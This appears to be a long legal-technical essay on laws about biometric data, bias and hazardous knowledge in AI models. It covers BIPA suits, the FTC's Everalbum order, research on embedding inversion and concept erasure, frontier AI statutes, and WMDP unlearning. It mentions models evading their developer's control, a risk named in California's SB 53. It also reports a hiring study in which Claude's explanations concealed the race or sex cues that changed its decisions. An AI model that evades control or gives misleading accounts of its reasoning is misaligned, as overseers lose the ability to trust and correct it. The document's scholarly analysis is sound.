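Even when data is clearly a biometric identifier, a company that does not have it owes no duty under BIPA. The law applies to companies that are "in possession" of identifiers or that collect or otherwise obtain them, and much face grouping now happens on people's own devices. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Courts had until then split over data that software creates and processes only on the user's device, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

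The Apple order deals with faceprints that the company also syncs to its servers in encrypted form. Apple argued that it could not possess data it cannot read. As Rijo explains, Rosenstengel held that Apple still controls the encrypted data because it can lock, move or delete them. Whether Apple controls the faceprints that remain on devices is another question for trial. AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) puts the amount at stake in the whole case at $32.5 billion. All these disputes rest on the assumption that the parties can locate each faceprint, which is reasonable for a file but would not be for a fact spread across a model's weights.

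### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

BIPA does not define "voiceprint". In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, a customer sued over an AI assistant that took drive-through orders. According to *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, a summary by the compliance company Kaamel, the court's 2022 ruling distinguished general features of a voice, such as pitch, volume and accent, from a combination of features that can identify one speaker. The case went ahead because the customer alleged that the system measured voices mechanically and used the results to recognise returning customers.

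*Delgado v. Meta* takes the idea of capability further. A Facebook user in Illinois sued Meta over voice messages and other audio she had sent through Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had kept only recordings and never used them to identify her. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed only part of the case. In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta on the rest without a trial, writing that "BIPA applies if it could", meaning if Meta could identify her from the data. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* reports that the evidence included links between recordings and accounts, and systems that match people by probability. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires users to enrol by submitting a voice sample under their name.

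Illston declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint, and Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately on this issue. It objected to treating a recording as a voiceprint merely because a company has the technical means to convert it into data that could identify the speaker (MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)). The objection has force because BIPA expressly excludes photographs, even though any company with a face recogniser can convert a photograph into an embedding. If the means of conversion were enough, a recording would become a voiceprint as soon as its owner acquired the right software. The better test is whether the company has computed something from the recording that distinguishes the speaker, which Meta's records and engineers should be able to show. The case was still continuing in September 2026 (Kimery's *Meta defeats California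 voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026)).

An Illinois state court certified a class of Siri users on the theory that Apple's speech recognition generates "feature vectors" that can identify a speaker from anything they say. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) describes the ruling, which decides only that the users can sue together. Speech recognition is meant to work out the words, but its activations may also reveal who spoke them. Under a test of use, Apple could answer that Siri's transcription ignores identity. But almost any speech recogniser could count as collecting voiceprints under a test of capability if an expert with a good probe can identify speakers from its activations, even when the system discards those activations a moment later.

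### The Everalbum order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoided most of these problems in its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC quotes the company telling users that it created a string of numbers "that we call a 'face embedding'" and that by turning on face recognition they agreed to its use. According to the FTC (2021), the app turned face recognition on automatically and gave users no way to turn it off, except in the European Union and in three US states with their own biometric privacy laws (Texas, Illinois and Washington). The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

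Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines a face embedding as any data, "such as a numeric vector", that a company derives wholly or partly from a picture of someone's face. The data need not describe facial geometry or make it possible to identify anyone. Read literally, the definition would even cover an estimate of a person's age based on a photo of their face. A definition this broad would cause trouble in a general statute, but it does little harm in an order against one company whose engineers knew which files the FTC meant.

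The order set three deadlines:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|
| Photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings derived from the photographs of users who had not expressly consented | 90 days |
| Any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with biometric information collected from Ever's users | 90 days |

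Everalbum had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it was legally required to preserve, such as evidence for pending litigation, if it described the material and the requirement in detail. In future it had to obtain express consent before using someone's photographs to create a face embedding or train a face recogniser, and explain those purposes separately from its privacy policy. The order runs for at least 20 years. Everalbum paid nothing and would owe civil penalties only if it violated the order, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*.

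The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete face embeddings because of what they were and whose photographs they came from, so the company could keep those of users who consented in time. It also had to delete models because of how it had built them, with no exception for consent. The FTC did not have to show that the weights still held information about anybody, and training records were enough to decide which models the order covered. The FTC later ordered other companies to delete models on similar grounds.

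The consent rule requires consent only from the user who uploaded the photographs, and Ever's terms had that user vouch for everyone else in them. If Ben uploads a picture of Ana and agrees to face recognition, Everalbum may create her embedding without asking her. Illinois's BIPA, as the Ninth Circuit reads it, requires Ana's own consent whenever the embedding can be used to identify her.

### Rebuilding faces and text from embeddings

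Companies often argue that an embedding is harmless in anyone's hands because nobody can turn it back into a face. Research has considerably weakened this argument. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Guangcan Mai and colleagues (2018) generated face images from embeddings alone and tested them on a face recogniser set to wrongly accept 0.1 per cent of comparisons between different people. The recogniser matched 95 per cent of the generated images to the original photograph and 58 per cent to a different photograph of the same person.

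Text embeddings can reveal even more. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, John Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings. Longer passages are harder to recover because an embedding of the same size has to encode more text.

Two papers weaken a further defence, that embeddings are meaningless without the model that made them. David McNeely-White and colleagues, in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, found that one face recogniser's embeddings can be compared with another's after little more than a rotation, with a small loss of accuracy. For text, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one model's space into another's without matching pairs to learn from or access to the original model. The translated embeddings still revealed sensitive information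 about the underlying documents.

These findings do not show that anyone could have reconstructed Zellmer's face from Facebook's signatures, which lasted a fraction of a second and came from a proprietary system. Zellmer offered the court no evidence that anyone could. But a judge should no longer accept a company's bare statement that an embedding cannot be reversed. The company should have to show who tried to reverse it, what access they had, and how well the results matched. The findings matter most when embeddings are stolen, because Ana cannot change her face as she would a stolen password.

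### One record per person

A stored embedding can be found, deleted separately, and checked for afterwards, which are the three things enforcers need. If a company keeps Ana's embedding under her name, an engineer can find it with an ordinary database search. If the embedding is unnamed, the engineer can compute a new one from her photograph and search for close matches. Deleting her record does not affect anyone else's. An auditor can then repeat the search, including in the backups, and finding nothing is evidence that the embedding is gone.

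A company that deletes Ana's embedding but keeps her photographs and the recogniser can compute the embedding again in a moment. Consent before creation therefore matters as much as deletion afterwards, and both BIPA and the Everalbum order require that consent.

The recogniser's weights are much harder to regulate. If a chatbot recites a novel, that shows it trained on the text. But a face recogniser can recognise people whose photographs it never trained on, so its ability to recognise Ana is no evidence that it trained on hers.

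Claimants are now running into this problem. In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the Chicago broadcaster Carol Marin, sued Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and several other companies, alleging that the companies built AI voice systems from their voiceprints without consent (Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*). Google and Meta asked the courts to dismiss the claims against them (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). According to Kaamel's summary, Google argues that the complaint does not identify which recordings Google used, or allege that anyone would recognise a claimant in its artificial voices. In a separate suit over faces, Meta similarly argues that the claimants cannot show it trained on their photographs (Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training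 Claims*).

Voice generators could provide better evidence than face recognisers. If a model imitated Marin closely when given only her name, the likeness would have to come from the weights. A good imitation from a supplied sample of her voice would prove much less, because the sample itself describes the voice. Without an imitation made from her name alone, the claimants need the companies' training records, which they can usually obtain only if a court first lets the case proceed.

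## Discrimination law: encoding race or sex versus using it

A face embedding may reveal traits that nobody meant to record, such as a person's race or sex. The internal representations of models that help decide whom to hire, lend to or treat may reveal such traits too. Discrimination law has so far governed the decisions, but a legislature could also ban these models from encoding a protected trait, meaning one on which the law forbids discrimination. Experiments on medical and hiring models suggest that such a ban would be a poor substitute for asking whether a model uses the trait.

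### Treatment, impact and the retreat of US agencies

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender charges women more because they are women. Under disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a claimant can challenge a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately affects a protected group, unless the policy meets a legitimate business need that the company cannot reasonably meet with a less unequal effect.

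Disparate treatment depends on whether race or sex affected the decision, and disparate impact depends on how outcomes compare across groups. Neither depends on whether a model encodes race or sex, so a ban on encoding them would be a new duty about what a model represents.

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since a 2025 executive order against it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money (Ogletree Deakins' *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability From Title VI Enforcement Regulations*). The health department did the same in July 2026 (LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, 2026). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule, effective 21 July, that the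 federal law on credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims. It is unclear whether the courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

Employers and landlords can still face disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court has recognised such claims under the federal employment and housing laws (Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*) and an agency cannot overrule those decisions. But where only disparate-treatment claims remain, a claimant has to show that the trait affected the decision, so it matters more than before whether a model uses the trait or only encodes it.

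### Two loan models with the same information

Suppose two lenders' models each hold the same two numbers for every applicant, an income in tens of thousands of dollars and a group, which is 0 or 1. Model 1 scores applicants by income alone, while Model 2 scores them by income plus 0.5 times the group.

| Applicant | Income | Group | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
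| Ana | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| David | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |

A probe that checks only whether the group number exceeds 0.5 identifies the applicant's group perfectly in both models, so a ban on encoding would treat the two lenders alike. But if each lender approves scores of 4.2 or more, the lender using model 1 rejects both Ben and Carla, who have the same income, while the lender using model 2 approves only Carla. Changing an applicant's group while keeping income fixed shows the difference, because only model 2's score changes.

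A claimant could also challenge Model 1 for disparate impact, because it approves David and nobody from group 0. The lender would answer that income predicts repayment. That argument is about outcomes and business need, and the probe's result is irrelevant to it.

### Testing whether a model uses a trait

Real models rarely store a trait as a separate number that a tester can change. Researchers start with a probe and then have to rule out other explanations for its accuracy. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which a probe is trained on random labels. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity. A probe that scores 95 per cent on real labels and 90 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. Probes on both loan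 models would pass this check easily, since two numbers per applicant give a probe little room to memorise thousands of random labels. But control tasks cannot show that a model uses the information.

The removal test described earlier checks more directly whether a model uses a property. Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied it to language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), removing properties such as a word's part of speech. As a control, they also removed random directions to see whether any deletion of that size would do similar damage. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property worsened the model's word predictions.

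This test needs a reliable way to remove a property. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, supplies one with a mathematical guarantee. Let X be an embedding and Z the group a person belongs to. A linear predictor computes b + WX, where training chooses b and W. The theorem says that no linear predictor of Z can do better than a constant guess if and only if

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i,

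which means that every group has the same average embedding. "Better" here refers to any convex loss, a family that includes the usual measures of error for training classifiers.

Half of the proof replaces each person's embedding with their group's average, which can't increase a linear predictor's expected loss if the loss is convex. If all the averages are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same answer, so its original loss was no lower than a constant guess would achieve. The method rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the group, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that meet the condition, this one changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

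For the four loan applicants, the method sets every group number to 0.5. It also has to change the incomes, because group 0 earns 3 on average and group 1 earns 5. It adds 1 to Ana's and Ben's incomes and subtracts 1 from Carla's and David's, making them 3, 5, 3 and 5. Model 1 now approves Ben and rejects Carla, although their actual incomes are the same. Model 1 never used the group, but because its scores changed, a careless investigator would conclude that it did. The removal test can therefore make a model seem to use a trait when it only uses something correlated with that trait.

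The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. Suppose Carla and David had earned 3 and 7 instead of 4 and 6. After erasure their incomes would be 2 and 6, against 3 and 5 for Ana and Ben. Both groups average 4, so no linear probe beats guessing, but checking whether an income is more than 1.5 away from 4 identifies the group every time. A neural network can learn this rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of erasure in shared embeddings, therefore also tests its erased embeddings against nonlinear predictors. It adds that a linear score may still tend to rank members of one group above those of another even when the groups' averages are equal. For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes repeating the erasure at every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to reconstruct the trait, but the theorem still doesn't cover nonlinear predictors.

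### Race in medical images

Much of the evidence on encoding and use comes from chest X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three large X-ray collections and smaller sets of other scans. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the group and the collection. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

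Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the models predicted race from the images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size gave 0.65 at most. The models still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers concluded that making such models "colorblind" might be impossible. They also wrote that AI models appear to use this ability to produce different health outcomes by race, but they did not test this. They trained most of the models to predict race, so their results show that the images contain information about race but do not show that a diagnostic model uses it.

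An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race*, tested more directly whether a network encodes race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, which they took as a sign that the network had learned to recognise race without being trained to.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed why that conclusion does not follow. They repeated the test on 127,118 X-rays from the CheXpert collection with four different frozen networks:

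| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted as accurately from a network never trained on X-rays as from the disease detector. Race was evidently readable from almost any summary of the image, so a successful probe is weak evidence of what disease training had added. Glocker and colleagues call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses race. Even "necessary" is a little strong, since linear probes can miss information.

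They found no strong evidence that the disease detector used race, but it still worked less well for some patients. The journal version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reports that after the researchers balanced the test data for race, age and disease rates, the detector found fluid around the lungs in 78 per cent of affected White patients and 72 per cent of affected Black patients.

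A larger experiment seemed to show that encoding a trait and using it are linked after all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on one hospital's X-rays, varying the disease, the trait, the training method and the settings. The more accurately a probe could read a trait from a model's embeddings, the more the model's error rates tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, and 0.71 for race when it was to find fluid around the lungs.

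Yang and colleagues also trained some models to hide the trait from a second network that tried to predict it. Methods like this narrowed the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy. The improvement in fairness did not reliably carry over to other hospitals, and in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and trait, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. But choosing the models that encoded a trait least gave fairer results at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the models that were fairest at the original one. This is the best experimental support for treating encoding as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that encoding caused the gaps, because training a model to hide a trait changes much else about the model.

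These studies used older image classifiers. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied general-purpose image models, whose embeddings others can build on. They used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each of ten findings, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, removed a trait's linear signal from the embeddings, retrained the classifier and recorded the drop in AUC.

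| Trait removed | AUC of a probe for the trait | Average drop in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing the trait that a probe read best had the least effect, and removing traits that go together with the disease in question, as heart failure does with fluid in the lungs, had the most. Removing race also did almost nothing for fairness, as the average gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences in how diseases and their signs are distributed between groups, along with statistical noise in the smaller groups.

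Their results do not refute Yang's, because they tested only linear use, with a simple classifier on frozen embeddings, whereas Yang's team trained whole networks for the task. A nonlinear probe could still predict sex and race from the edited embeddings, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 respectively. An inspector using a linear probe would have certified that these embeddings contained no information about race, and a hospital could then have added a network that recovered it.

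### Hiring decisions before and after an edit

Researchers can test whether a language model that screens job applicants uses race or sex by changing the name on a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to invite the person to an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

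In a simple version of the task, the instruction kept differences in interview rates close to zero. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Every model that showed a bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from about 2 points to 11.

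The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had reversed its decision when the apparent race or sex was changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either trait. An employer who relied on those explanations would have had no warning of what looks like disparate treatment. The name swap detected it without access to the model's activations.

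The researchers then edited the activations of four models whose weights anyone can download. They ran pairs of artificial applications through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the direction u from one average towards the other, after some rescaling. During screening they replaced each list of activations v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If one group averages 4 along u and the other 6, everybody is moved to 5. They did this for race and sex at every layer and every token.

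The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé's only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, which suggests the direction captured something more general than a list of names. On a standard test of general knowledge, three models lost about one percentage point or less and the fourth lost 3.7.

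Editing the race and sex directions changed the biased decisions, which is good evidence that those directions contributed to them. The models may still have encoded race or sex after the edits. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralise the traits' influence on decisions, not to erase every trace of them. Their experiments covered only two racial groups and two sexes and left out detailed job descriptions, so an employer would have to repeat the tests on its own hiring process.

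### The case for banning the encoding itself

A ban on encoding race is attractive because a model cannot use information about race that its activations do not contain, whatever task someone later gives it. A duty about use applies to one decision process at a time, and the results from Yang's team show that a model can pass at one hospital and fail at the next. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every future use, but it could try to remove information about a trait once.

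A ban on encoding race or sex would also spare claimants from proving that a model used it. This would help most with medical images, because nobody can change the race in an X-ray the way they can change a name on a résumé. Gichoya's team warned that a radiologist looking at the same image could not tell whether a model was misdiagnosing patients because of their race. The advantage is smaller in hiring and lending, where an outsider can test for use by swapping names through an ordinary query interface, but needs the model's activations to train a probe that tests for encoding.

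### The case against

The main difficulty is that protected traits correlate with many other things. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Other data can be less revealing. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasounds, and seemed to do so through other differences between the groups. But a ban on any readable trace of race would have covered even Glocker's network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The legislature would need to set a threshold, and a threshold for linear probes would miss information that only nonlinear probes can read.

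Removing the correlated information can also cause problems. In the loan example, complete linear erasure made the lender ignore a real difference in income and treat Ben and Carla differently although they earned the same. A US court might regard an adjustment that depends on group membership as itself disparate treatment. In medicine, losing this information can endanger patients. Yang's team points out that sex directly causes differences in some diseases, such as breast cancer, and that a model should then rely on it to the extent that it matters.

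A ban could also make bias harder to find. Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and Gichoya's team recommends that medical datasets include race for this reason. In the EU, amendments to the AI Act, separate from the unfinished data protection proposals, took effect in July 2026. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, must keep the sensitive data secure, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. The article extends the permission to other providers and to companies that deploy AI systems. The wider duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit,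 now start only on 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

The condition about synthetic data could matter in practice. Karvonen and Marks found their race and sex directions using artificial applications, so a provider might struggle to argue that it needed data on real applicants' race to find such directions. It would have a better argument for using real data to check whether the edited model treats actual applicants equally.

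Article 4a governs the records used to look for bias, and its deletion rule does not require the corrected model to be free of the trait. This division is sensible. A regulator can demand further tests when a probe result is strong, such as name swaps, removal experiments and error rates for each group. If the probe result were the offence, model 1 would be penalised along with model 2, and a developer could avoid liability by hiding the trait from linear probes without changing any decisions.

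## Hazardous knowledge: laws on dangerous capability and attempts to remove it

Legislators who fear AI-assisted weapons could ban models that hold the relevant knowledge, just as they could ban models that encode race, but so far they have not. The main American and European rules on the most powerful models depend on how much computing went into training, what a model can do and what steps its developer took. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models or to prevent models from learning it in the first place. Their results suggest that a legal duty to keep such knowledge out of models would be very hard to enforce.

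### How the rules describe a dangerous model

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to regulating the knowledge a model contains. It required companies to tell the government about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that threaten security, such as helping non-experts to design biological weapons. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot trained to refuse questions about viruses would still have counted if a little more training could make it answer them.

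The order still measured danger by performance at tasks. It required companies to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the model did in safety tests, but it banned nothing. Until officials wrote technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

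California's SB 53, signed that September, is the first American state law on the most powerful models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

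- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These are all things a model does. A model that contains the knowledge to make a nerve agent but never helps anybody make one creates no catastrophic risk, although the chance that it will help somebody may create such a risk.

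Under California's SB 53, a developer does not break the law merely by having a model with a dangerous capability. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. If it finds that a model can give expert help with a nerve agent, it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or misleads the public about the risk. SB 53 defines "model weight", but only to protect weights from theft and tampering. An earlier draft had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which legislators merged into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

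New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have imposed a real capability duty by forbidding large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The governor then negotiated a replacement. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban and copies California's compute threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a law about transparency and reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027,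 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Developers who sign it must assess and reduce risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code lists filtering the training data as one possible safety measure, alongside filtering a model's answers and training it to refuse. A developer who reduces the risk by other means therefore need not leave hazardous knowledge out of the training data.

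| Rule | Compute threshold | What makes a model dangerous | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Performance at dangerous tasks, including after easy modification | Report to the government | Revoked |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | What the model might do in a catastrophic incident | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | In force |
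| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ (presumption) | Capabilities that create systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks | In force |

None of the four imposes a duty based on the knowledge held in a model's weights. They mostly impose process duties, using compute to determine which models are covered and capability to define what developers must assess.

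Regulators also have few means of checking a developer's account of what its model can do. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the two state laws require summaries of certain risk assessments rather than the underlying test data, and that neither provides for independent verification. The EU code lets companies define how much risk is acceptable. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights. With the weights, the government could run its own tests, though it would still have to decide what to test for.

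### Models made to produce abuse images

The UK has chosen a purpose duty for one kind of model. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

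The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains what the offence targets. Offenders take ordinary image generators, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, found a web page linking to models that depicted 128 named victims. The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse.

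A prosecutor can prove the purpose of such a model with ordinary evidence, such as a folder of training images, an advertisement or messages between buyer and seller. The prosecutor does not have to show that the weights contain a copy of any image, whereas GEMA had to show this for its lyrics. The act also allows for weights being unreadable by giving people accused of possessing or supplying a generator a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect.

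The offence fits less well when a model has a lawful purpose and a foreseeable criminal use. Suppose somebody adapts an image generator for legal adult pornography, but it also produces abuse images when users ask. The maker could argue that it was not "made or adapted for" that use. A new EU prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, deals with this case. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting abuse images, the prohibition covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. INHOPE stresses that this is not a general ban on image generators. A provider can comply by adding safeguards, even if the weights could still produce the images without them.

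Testing is a problem under both approaches, because someone who checks whether a model can make abuse images may commit a crime if it makes them. The British act provides defences for the investigation of crime, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom. Ministers will also be able to authorise other organisations to hold these generators for testing.

The British offence does not appear to be in force yet. Section 72 was not in force at Royal Assent, and the official online text marks it as "prospective", with no start date. The images themselves are already illegal in the UK, whether or not a model produced them.

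### What the WMDP questions measure

Removing dangerous knowledge requires a way to measure it. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry.

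The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge or a stepping stone to it. The researchers removed questions that were too sensitive to publish. A high score shows that a model can recognise the right answers to specialist questions, but not that it could guide somebody through making a weapon, which would also take planning, practical skill and the ability to work out why a step had failed.

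The scores also need correcting for guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

A score of 64 per cent therefore means that the model knows about half of the answers, since a model that knew nothing would average 25 per cent by guessing at random. That baseline is a little too low, because a model can get some of the biology questions right without knowing any biology, by using cues such as the length of the answers. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) found this in *Deep Ignorance*, and made a version of the test without the questions that were easiest to exploit in this way.

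A low score, like any failed search, is weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. This matters for unlearning because the methods usually train a model to do badly on the kind of material being tested.

### How RMU changes a model

Li and colleagues also proposed a method of unlearning, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains the model a little further on two collections of text, one about the dangerous subject and one about ordinary subjects. The method picks one layer, and the training minimises

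‖h′(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(y) − h(y)‖².

Here x is dangerous text, y is ordinary text, and h and h′ are the activations of the original and edited models at the chosen layer. The vector u is a fixed, randomly chosen direction, c scales it up, and α sets how much weight the ordinary text gets. The left-hand term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless target, while the right-hand term keeps those for ordinary text where they were.

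Suppose the layer has two neurons and the random target is (12, 9). A sentence about growing viruses gives (4, 5), so the left-hand term is 8² + 4² = 80. Training changes the weights until that sentence gives something close to (12, 9), while a sentence about baking bread, which gave (1, 5) before training, must still give roughly (1, 5). Later layers then receive meaningless input for the virus sentence and their usual input for the bread sentence.

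The method worked well by its own measure. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, it reduced the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent. The score on a test of general knowledge fell by only one point. After the correction for guessing, the share of biology questions the model answered correctly fell from 52 to 8 per cent.

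A biology score of 31.2 per cent is still above what guessing would produce. With 1,273 questions, random guesses would usually score within about 2.4 points of 25 per cent. The excess may come from leftover knowledge or from cues in the wording, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

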